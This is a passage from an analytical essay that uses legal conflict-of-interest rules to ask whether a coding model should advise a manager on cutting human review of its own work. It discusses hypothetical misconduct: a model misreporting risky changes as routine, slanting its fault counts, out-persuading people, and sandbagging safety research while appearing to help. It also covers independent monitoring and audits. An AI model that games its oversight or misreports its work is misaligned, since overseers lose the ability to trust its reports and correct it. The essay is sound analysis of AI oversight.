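The comparison with a joint project seems better for Priya's question about general policy, but it would stop being better if something went wrong. Suppose 3,000 people go unpaid one Friday, and an engineer suspects that the model described a risky change as routine to get it through review. If Priya then asks the same model how wide the investigation should be, it is advising on an accusation against itself. Fulton's lawyer was in a similar position in the case the Second Circuit (1993) decided, and no waiver could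 keep him in the trial, although he might have been a good choice before the accusation. An investigation has no judge, but it does have sides, and someone other than the model should decide which logs to open.

### Could Priya's consent be informed?

Perhaps nobody can give Priya the explanation that informed consent requires. The supplier may not know whether the model's advice is slanted on this question, or in which direction. The law firm in the J-M Manufacturing case knew about its conflict and kept quiet, so the court could say what it should have disclosed. In Priya's case, the honest disclosure might be that the advice could be wrong by an unknown amount. A waiver based on that disclosure would resemble the open-ended waivers that courts usually reject.

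Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure would help much even where the conflict is known. Companies that must declare a conflict tend to either bury it in terms of use that nobody reads or show notices so often that people dismiss them. Aguirre and colleagues want developers to remove clear conflicts by design and prominently disclose any that remain.

Still, people sometimes consent sensibly to risks that nobody can measure, as patients do when they join a trial of a new drug. Priya could ask how large the slant would have to be before it changed her decision. Suppose each serious fault costs $10,000 to put right. If *S* is the number of serious faults that full review catches in a year, the cut lets through 0.9*S* of them, and it pays for itself only if

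0.9 × *S* × $10,000 < $200,000

This holds if *S* is 22 or less. The model's estimate was ten, so the cut makes sense unless the model has missed more than half of the serious faults. Priya does not know how large the slant is, but she now knows how large it would have to be to matter, and a sample of 30 faults could give her a fair idea of whether it is that large. Her consent seems reasonably well informed if she goes ahead after checking such a sample, but not if she goes ahead because of the model's confident tone.

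### Can the model talk her into it?

Judge Newman warned trial judges not to let a lawyer with a conflict explain it to the client. A model might be more persuasive in that conversation than any lawyer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

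In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. They then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral instead. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

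| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Coaching did not significantly improve their results. The AI system normally wrote 294 words in under a second. It stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace.

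Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the amount of information. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across all groups the number of claims correlated strongly with how far opinions moved. The number of *accurate* claims correlated less strongly. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that someone had lied to them had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

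The conversations also affected behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers mention the danger that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit them. But Priya should be harder to persuade than the participants in the experiments. The systems in the experiments had instructions to change people's minds, and her model presumably has none. She is also an engineer deciding about her own product, while the participants were strangers discussing public policy. The AI systems' lead was modestly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

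A model can also learn to persuade without being instructed to. Benthall and Shekman point out that a system trained to increase some number, such as clicks on advertisements, can learn to present choices in a way that draws uninformed consent, even if no one designed it to. A model trained on customer approval could learn to make a cut in review sound safe. It would do so by giving Priya a long, quick answer full of figures from her own records, the style that worked in the experiments.

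Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for decisions than for opinions, because a decision stays in effect until someone reverses it. By the autumn Priya may no longer find the argument convincing, but her engineers will still be reading one change in ten unless she has changed their instructions.

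### Who can consent for the people on the payroll?

The calculation of whether the cut pays for itself assumed that Priya's company bears the whole cost of each fault. Suppose it bears only $2,000 of the $10,000, and the rest falls on employees who miss a rent payment or have to fight a bank. Then even at the independent count of 45 extra faults, the company loses $90,000 and saves $200,000, so it comes out $110,000 ahead, while the employees lose $360,000. Priya could know all this and still consent, and her consent would be informed and, from the company's point of view, rational.

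A loyal model would not solve this problem, because a model that served only Priya's company ought to recommend the cut. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a similar objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He imagines a user who has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general, so his loyal assistant delays the visitor's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty includes the user's own concern for others, and that developers could require every assistant to give other people's interests some minimum weight. They admit that their approach would not restrain a user who lacks that concern.

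It is hard to say who could consent for the employees. The employers who buy the software could, in a sense, if Priya told them about the change and they remained customers. But the employees are the ones who could miss their rent, and most of them did not choose the software and cannot leave it. A union might speak for some of them. Priya has a similar problem to the directors in *Forrest v. Baeza*, because her company gains from the risk it would be accepting for others.

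But the same argument could count against ordinary business decisions that we accept. Companies decide every day how carefully to inspect brakes, baby food and lifts, without getting consent from everyone who might be hurt. The law sets minimum standards and makes companies pay for the harm they cause. If Priya's company had to pay the full $10,000 for each fault, her interests and the employees' would largely coincide. The risk to outsiders is therefore a reason to make her company liable, but it does not show that she may never take advice from a model with a stake in the answer.

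The model's conflict adds a risk that the estimate behind the decision is wrong in the same way everywhere. A lawyer who shades her advice harms her own clients, but if a thousand companies ask the same model about code review, they may all receive the same undercount. A regulator who compared the companies would not see the error, because they would all agree.

### Would a rational manager want this adviser?

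Charles Schwarz's lawyer failed the Second Circuit's "no rational defendant" test. According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, *US v. Schwarz* (2002), the lawyer's conflict of interest led him to give up a "plausible alternative defense strategy".

Priya can check whether the model's answer includes an obvious alternative to her plan, which is to keep reading every change that touches wages or bank details and sample only the rest. A good adviser would mention it. If the model compares only full review with reviewing one change in ten, that omission should worry her more than any single number in the answer.

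Even so, a rational manager might well want to hear from the model. It can go through every change and every review in minutes, which no outside engineer would do for a reasonable fee. Priya can also ask several advisers and ignore any of them, whereas Schwarz had one lawyer conducting his defence, and the jury would never hear an argument that lawyer left out. The situation that most resembles Schwarz's is one where a manager relies on the model alone, without a test, when other people stand to lose their wages, and that would be hard to defend.

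The Kentucky court rejected even a second lawyer's advice as a remedy. For AI advisers, whether a second opinion helps depends on who gives it. A rival company's model has no obvious reason to favour Priya's model, and in the experiments on self-preference, models favoured whichever name they believed was their own. But if models tend to overrate AI in general, as the salary estimates suggest they may, switching to a rival would not remove that bias. Priya's own reviewers do not share it, but they have the opposite conflict, because their jobs may depend on her keeping full review.

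An outside engineer who earns the same fee whatever he concludes has neither problem. As long as Priya can find one, only particular advisers have the conflict and she can avoid it. Minton thought a defendant in Kentucky could not. But the engineer has to understand the code. If the model writes nearly all of it and people read less every year, he will depend more and more on the model's explanation of how it works. Priya's decision affects this too, because engineers who have read one change in ten will be less able to give her a second opinion next time.

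## Full ban, partial ban or safeguards

Priya's company could decide in advance what its coding model may do when somebody asks how closely to check the model's work. The company could exclude the model entirely, take facts from it but leave the recommendation and the decision to people, accept its recommendation after someone independent has reviewed it, or use it only when nobody else can do the job. A regulator would have the same options for every company that buys such a model.

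### A full ban

Under a full ban, the model writes code but has no part in any question about review. Priya would hire two outside engineers to classify last year's 150 faults. If a sample of 30 takes them an afternoon, all 150 would take five afternoons and cost about $6,000 at an invented rate of $150 an hour each. They would find 50 serious faults, and she would keep full review. If she relied on the model instead, she would save $200,000 but let through faults that would cost $450,000 to fix.

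The ban causes more trouble for small questions that come up all day. A reviewer may want to know why the model rewrote the function that calculates overtime, or which part of a change it could not test. Under a full ban he has to work that out from the code, so he will read more slowly and probably miss some things that the model's answers would have included.

A full ban would also probably not stop the model from influencing its own review. The model writes a description of each change, and often the tests, and reviewers use both to decide how closely to check it. If the ban covers only direct questions about review, the model can still influence the answers through its descriptions. If the ban covers the descriptions too, reviewers lose material that helps them find faults.

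### Facts from the model, judgement from people

A rule for trial lawyers suggests a narrower ban. Suppose Daniel's lawyer was the only other person in the room when Ruth promised him a yearly payment from the garden centre. If Ruth later denies it in court, Daniel needs his lawyer's testimony. Under the American Bar Association's Rule 3.7, a lawyer may not act as an advocate at a trial in which she is likely to be a necessary witness. Daniel's lawyer can testify, but someone else has to argue his case at the trial.

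According to the comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.7 Lawyer as Witness*, if one person is both witness and advocate, jurors may not know whether to treat a statement as proof or as "an analysis of the proof". A witness testifies to what she knows personally, while an advocate explains and comments on other people's evidence. The Oregon State Bar quotes a federal appeals court on a related point, that juries should decide on the facts and not on how much they trust the advocates.

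Daniel cannot waive the rule because it protects the administration of justice and not one client's interests, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.7 Lawyer as Witness*. Texas is more lenient when a lawyer expects to give evidence that badly damages her own client. Under the Texas rule in the University of Houston Law Center's *III. Advocate*, she may stay on the case if the client consents after full disclosure.

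The lawyer loses only the advocate's role. She can still testify, as the ABA's *Understanding the Advocate-Witness Rule* (2016) explains, and do much of the other work on the case, according to the conclusion of the ABA's *Professional Responsibility in Litigation* (2016). A colleague from her firm can usually take over in court, because jurors are unlikely to confuse two people.

Under this pattern, Priya's model could report how many faults the engineers caught, which changes touched bank details and which tests it ran. It could not recommend that the engineers review one change in ten, and it would have no access to the settings that control review.

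"Ten of the faults were serious" sounds like testimony but is analysis, so Priya would have to ask for something narrower. For each of the 150 faults, the model could report whose pay the change would have affected and what data it would have exposed, and an engineer would then decide whether the fault was serious. The model's account could still be slanted, because it might leave out awkward facts even if everything it reports is true. In court, the other side's lawyer would find the gaps by cross-examination. Priya needs someone who can ask the model follow-up questions and check its answers against the same logs.

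Rule 3.7 supports only part of this arrangement. Its drafters worried mainly about confusion between evidence and argument, and they left bias to the conflict rules. Courts routinely hear biased witnesses, including the parties themselves, and rely on the other side to expose the bias. So the rule is a good reason to separate evidence from argument, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence will be unbiased.

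The rule has three exceptions, which carry over fairly well to a model's advice on its own oversight. One lets a lawyer be both advocate and witness if nobody disputes her testimony. Another lets her do both if she testifies about her fees, since the judge has seen her work and depends less on her opponents to test what she says. Similarly, if the model suggests deleting a test that duplicates another, an engineer can quickly see that the two are identical, so letting the model recommend it does little harm.

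The last exception is for substantial hardship to the client. The court weighs the client's loss against the danger to the other side and to the tribunal, and may consider whether the parties could have foreseen the problem. A company that dismisses its reviewers and then argues that only the model understands the code would have a weak case under that test, because it could have foreseen the hardship.

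### Independent advice as a condition

A company could also let the model recommend the cut in review, but forbid anyone to adopt it until an engineer with no stake had examined the question. The American Bar Association's Resolution 113E and Rule 1.8(a) use independent lawyers in a similar way. If the company followed Resolution 113E, its approval would have to specify what it was accepting, such as review of one change in ten for six months, with full review of anything that touches wages. A general approval of "lighter review" would cover risks that nobody had looked at.

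This costs less than a full ban. At the same rate of pay, two engineers would classify a sample of 30 faults for $1,200. If the model's count is as wrong as it was in Priya's case, adopting the cut would cost the company and its customers' employees a combined $250,000. Assuming the sample would expose the error, it is worth paying for if the chance of such an error is at least about one in 200.

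The engineers should classify the sample before they see the model's recommendation, since people who have just seen the number ten tend to choose a number close to it. Even then, their approval would not count as consent from the people whose wages are at risk.

### Is another model independent?

Finding and briefing an outside engineer takes days, while a second AI model could review the same records in minutes. Whether that model would count as independent is similar to a question that lawyers settle by imputation, which means treating one lawyer's conflict as shared by every lawyer in the firm.

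Nebraska has its own version of the American Bar Association's Rule 1.10, which covers when one lawyer's conflict also bars the rest of her firm. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.10. Imputation of conflicts of interest; general rule*, if a conflict with another client bars one lawyer, it bars her colleagues too, because a firm is "essentially one lawyer" where loyalty is concerned. A conflict that comes from a lawyer's personal interest bars her colleagues only if it creates a significant risk to their work.

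In one example from the comments, a lawyer's political beliefs make her unfit to represent someone, but a colleague who doesn't share them can take the case. In another, she owns the opposing company, and the whole firm is disqualified because loyalty to her may make her colleagues pursue the case less forcefully. When a lawyer changes firms, the ABA's version also allows screening in some cases, which means the new firm keeps her away from the matter while her colleagues work on it. Maine adopted this in 2018, according to *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.10*.

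Screening works in a law firm because the screened colleague is a different person from the lawyer with the conflict. A fresh copy of Priya's model resembles a screened colleague in that it has not seen the earlier conversation, but it is more like the same lawyer because it has had the same training. If that training led the first copy to class a missed payment as minor, the fresh copy will probably do the same.

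Whether a different model from the same developer shares the conflict depends on where the slant comes from. If the developer trained its models to make its products look reliable, the other model shares the conflict, as in the case of the lawyer who owns the opposing company. If the undercount is a quirk of one model, the case is more like the political beliefs example, and the other model may not have the same slant.

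A rival's model belongs to a different firm, so imputation would not apply to it. But it may have learned from much of the same text. The table shows whether each kind of slant is likely to affect the rival's model too. The entries are inferences, except for the preference for a name, which Lehr and colleagues tested.

| Why the first model undercounts | Another copy | Same developer's other model | A rival's model |
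|---|---|---|---|
| It favours its own name | Yes, unless nobody tells it whose code it is | Possibly | Unlikely |
| It has a blind spot for some faults | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Its developer gains from lighter review | Yes | Yes | Only if the rival gains too |
| It overrates AI in general | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The comparison with law firms fails when interests are hidden. A 2022 opinion of New Jersey's ethics committee, reproduced in Justia's *Imputing Conflicts of Interest That Are Based on a Personal Interest*, cites the American Law Institute's remark that colleagues may not know about a lawyer's personal interest. In a firm, that ignorance is reassuring, because lawyers can't favour a colleague's investment if they don't know about it. Ignorance gives no such protection with AI models, because two models can share a slant from their training that nobody at either developer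 has noticed.

Even a second model with unrelated errors may not help enough. Suppose a rival's model also overlooks 40 of the 50 serious faults, but independently of the first. Both would overlook about 32 of the 50, since 80 per cent of 80 per cent is 64 per cent, and together they would find 18. The cut is worth making if there are 22 serious faults or fewer, so Priya would still make the wrong decision, and with more confidence because she had asked twice.

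### Auditors, and who pays them

People have conflicts of interest too, including Priya's reviewers and the model's developer. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026) object to letting AI developers assess themselves. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, and Hadfield is a professor of AI governance.

Both are associated with a proposal to give the job to private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The government would set safety goals and license the auditors, which would compete to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five of them.

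In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that these schemes bring back the conflict they are meant to remove, because the developers would usually choose and pay the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took their securities to whichever credit-rating agency would rate them well, and competition made the agencies lenient. Supporters answer that the government could revoke a lax auditor's licence. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the audits, and that the schemes are based on the premise that they lack it.

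Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post, finds a similar weakness in a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body. AI companies would help to develop the body's first tests, and it would only "eventually" write its own. The post compares this with FINRA, the body that US brokerage firms fund to regulate them. A law professor who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 found sanctions against 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. That count alone doesn't show whether the regulator was soft or few bankers broke its rules in such deals.

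There are other ways to arrange the funding. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a proposal to accredit AI auditors under independence rules like those for the private bodies that certify products in the European Union. Each company would also have something like an audit committee to deal with the auditors. Weil would make AI developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk pays if its judgement is wrong. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment would cause fires in the buildings they covered.

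An insurer could give Priya a more honest answer than the model or its developer. If her company had to pay the full $10,000 for every serious fault, an insurer that had counted properly would expect the cut to add $450,000 in claims. The premium would rise by more than the $200,000 she hoped to save, and she would drop the plan. But an insurer prices only what the company has to pay. If employees bear most of the cost, the premium may rise by less than $200,000, and the cut would go ahead. Weil concedes that insurers also have little reason to price a catastrophe accurately if it would cost more than their capital, since they could not pay for it. He would keep public oversight for those risks.

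Priya should notice who chooses the outside engineer. If the model's supplier recommends and pays him, he has the same conflict as the rating agencies. If Priya chooses and pays him, he may want her to hire him again and may guess that she is hoping for a yes. She could reduce that pressure by fixing his fee in advance and letting someone who won't benefit from the saving choose him.

### No one may judge their own cause

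The objection to letting developers or their models grade themselves reflects an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which holds that no one should be judge in their own cause. The maxim appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke applied it to an English college of physicians that claimed the power to fine and imprison doctors who practised without its licence. The college was therefore acting as both judge and party.

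Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) quotes two arguments for the maxim from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The first, about accuracy, is that people act for their own benefit and so make poor judges of their own disputes. The second, about fairness, is that if one side may judge the case, the other has an equal claim to do so. In Priya's case, if the model may decide how serious its faults are, the people whose wages it failed to pay could reasonably ask to decide too.

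A third argument applies even if the judge gets the answer right. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, argues that even an innocent president who shuts down an investigation into himself cannot persuade doubters of his innocence. Similarly, a model's advice that it needs less checking may be correct, but it gives people who already doubted the model no reason to stop.

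U.S. federal law turns part of the maxim into a fixed rule for judges. Under section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a judge must step aside whenever people might reasonably question her impartiality. The parties can waive this general ground if she first explains it fully on the record. But section 455(e) forbids her to accept a waiver of the specific grounds listed in section 455(b), which include personal bias, personal knowledge of disputed facts, earlier work as a lawyer in the same matter, and a financial interest in a party "however small".

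A judge who owns a single share in one of the parties therefore cannot hear the case, even if both sides consent. A lawyer with the same share could normally ask her client for consent. The statute includes no explanation for the difference, but one likely reason is that a judge decides the case, while a client can ignore a lawyer's advice. Parties may also feel unable to refuse a waiver to someone who will rule on their case.

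Personal knowledge of the facts disqualifies a judge but makes a witness useful. This distinction helps sort the jobs that Priya might give her model. Because the model knows the code, she has reason to consider its evidence, but also reason not to let it decide which of its own changes skip review.

Section 455(f) also lets a judge cure some conflicts by giving up a financial interest in a party. She can sometimes stay on the case this way if she had already spent substantial time on it when the interest came to light, provided the outcome could not have substantially affected that interest. A supplier could similarly end any discount for customers who review less. A slant from training would be harder to remove, because it can't be sold like a financial interest and may go unnoticed.

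### When there is nobody else

The ban in section 455 has an exception that is not in the statute. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Will* (1980), thirteen federal trial judges had sued the government because Congress had cancelled their cost-of-living raises. The Constitution forbids Congress to cut a sitting federal judge's pay. The outcome would affect the pay of every federal judge, so every judge who could hear the case had a financial interest in it.

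The Court relied on the rule of necessity, under which a conflicted judge may sit when every available judge has the same conflict. It traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford judged a case in which he was a party, because no one could appoint a substitute. Bayer (2007) quotes a later summary in *The Rule of Necessity*: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The Court reasoned that section 455 assumes another judge can take over. If nobody could, disqualification would deny people a court.

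The judges then ruled partly against themselves. The Court held that Congress had acted unconstitutionally in cancelling two of the four raises after they took effect, but it upheld the other two cancellations because Congress had made them before the raises took effect. One case does not show that interested judges are reliable, but these judges at least had to publish their reasons, so anyone could check whether the distinction made sense.

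Vermeule doubts that the rule was necessary. Perhaps no court should have heard the case if every judge was biased, and the judges could have taken their complaint to Congress like anyone else. The best defence he finds is that protecting judges' pay also protects the public, because it keeps politicians from punishing judges for their decisions.

His doubt is decisive for Priya, because necessity is a poor argument for reducing oversight while the existing oversight can continue. If the model were the only source of advice on whether to review less, she could do without the advice and keep reading every change. That costs $200,000 a year, but it denies nobody a hearing and puts no one's wages at risk.

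Necessity is a better argument where people cannot do the work at all. Anthropic's monitor made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 about whether to let its agents act. If a person took ten seconds over each and worked 160 hours a month, the job would need about 17,000 people. Software must therefore do the checking, but not necessarily software from the same family as the agents. The company also chose to run that many agents. A rule that excused self-review whenever people couldn't keep up would reward the companies that expand fastest, unless it also took into account whether the company could have foreseen the problem, as courts do under Rule 3.7.

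### Vermeule's case for letting people judge themselves

Vermeule argues more broadly that the maxim is only half true. Public bodies break it constantly. Legislators draw the boundaries of their own districts and set their own pay. Government agencies investigate people, charge them and then decide their cases. He thinks anyone who objects that a decision-maker has a stake must also ask whether someone without a stake could do the job, and what would be lost by using them.

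Sometimes no impartial judge exists. If the highest court does not decide the limits of its own power, some other body must, and that body will then be deciding the limits of its own power. In other cases an impartial judge exists but costs too much. Vermeule's example is a local tennis tournament, where players in the early rounds call their own lines and referees appear only for the final matches. Priya could do something similar by letting the model check small changes to on-screen wording while people read everything that touches wages. But each tennis player calls the balls on her own side, so either can retaliate against a bad call. That gives the players a reason to be fair that the model lacks.

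His strongest argument here is expertise, because people with a stake often know the most, and removing them can leave the decision to someone who knows too little. For this reason the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on their cases, although Coke had objected to a similar arrangement in 1610. Priya's model probably has better information about the code than any outsider, but she can use that information without letting the model decide. An agency's critics cannot easily separate the two when the agency's expertise lies in judging the case.

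Vermeule also defends self-judging as a way to keep institutions independent. The framers of the US Constitution let Congress set its own pay because they feared that whoever paid the legislators would control them. This argument doesn't support the model, because Priya is supposed to control it and nobody has a reason to protect it from her. The argument might support an independent monitor, which the team that builds the agents should not be able to switch off.

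Vermeule's last argument concerns motivation. James Madison hoped that ambitious politicians in rival institutions would check one another, but Vermeule thinks nothing guarantees this. A company could try a version of Madison's idea by scoring one model for writing code that passes review and another for finding faults in that code. The reviewer would then have a bias against the author. The company would have to test whether the two biases cancel out, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many pass review.

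Where self-judging has to stay, Vermeule suggests looking for protections other than a new judge. The framers let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not abuse the power. Priya could similarly raise the bar by accepting the cut only if it would still be worthwhile with the model's count of serious faults tripled. Ten faults would become 30, which is over the limit of 22, so she would refuse. If she doubled the count instead, she would get 20 and go ahead. The safeguard therefore depends on a margin that she has to choose before she knows how large the slant is.

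Vermeule would add each further precaution only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. A full ban is hard to justify by that test in Priya's company, because keeping the decision with people and checking a sample remove most of the danger for about $1,200. The test is less helpful for a system that could do enormous harm, because nobody can put a figure on the benefit of one more precaution there.

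### Using AI for safety research

AI researchers disagree about that harder case. Many expect to need AI systems for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that automating this work safely could matter a great deal, because human researchers may not keep pace with AI development without AI help.

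Carlsmith distinguishes between empirical work, in which people can check the result of an experiment, and conceptual work, in which there may be no experiment that shows whether an argument is right. He would use AI help with the empirical work to make people better at evaluating the conceptual work. One danger he considers is that models might deliberately do poor research while appearing to help. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are empirical work, since people had written the tests before the agents started. Priya's question falls between the two, because a sample can show whether the model classifies faults well, but no quick test shows how much review is enough.

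Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the plan to have AI solve the alignment problem for more powerful systems. They argue that an AI capable of doing so would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people who cannot solve the problem themselves would struggle to tell a real solution from a convincing mistake. If they are right, independent advice cannot safeguard such work, because no human adviser could check it. Their argument is much weaker for ordinary code review, where outside engineers can still tell whether the code would have left somebody unpaid.

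Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to change the kind of system that gives the advice. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. It could help with research and guard against AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking it if that chance was too high.

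In Priya's company, such a system might estimate a 3 per cent chance that a change would leave somebody unpaid, and a person would have decided beforehand that anything above 1 per cent goes to an engineer. This separates judging from acting, much as Rule 3.7 separates testimony from advocacy. If the approach worked, the adviser would have no interest in its own survival or reputation. Any blind spots from its training data would remain, and somebody would still have to establish that the system had no goals. Bengio founded LawZero to develop the approach, and because it is a non-profit organisation, it has no commercial motive to play down the need for supervision.

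### Lost information and enforcement

One objection to any ban is that the model has information nobody else has. Courts face this problem when a lawyer might have to testify. According to the State Bar of Arizona, a lawyer is not a necessary witness if the same facts can come from another source. Most of what Priya needs is clearly available from other sources. The faults, the changes and the engineers' comments are in the company's records, and she can find out how the model behaves by giving it planted faults to classify.

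That leaves the model's own account of why it did something. This is sometimes useful, for example to the reviewer who wants to know about the overtime function, and a partial ban lets him ask. But it is also the hardest information for outsiders to verify, so losing it harms a company less than it might seem. English courts once chose jurors from the neighbourhood, who might already know about the case. Modern courts exclude people with prior knowledge and accept a less informed jury because witnesses can supply the facts.

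The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban. An engineer can ask the model in a separate window whether the review is worth the trouble, then present the answer as his own. This objection holds for a ban on recommendations, and no company could police every conversation. Conflict rules for lawyers have the same weakness, since clients rarely complain about conflicts they haven't noticed.

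The company can control decisions more easily than conversations. An administrator can take a few minutes to deny the model's account permission to change the review settings, and there will be a record if anyone reverses this. The company can also require two people to sign any reduction in review and attach the engineers' sample. An engineer who had privately asked the model for advice could still propose the cut, but his colleagues would see ten serious faults out of 30 in the sample, and he would have to explain why the model had counted only ten in the whole year.
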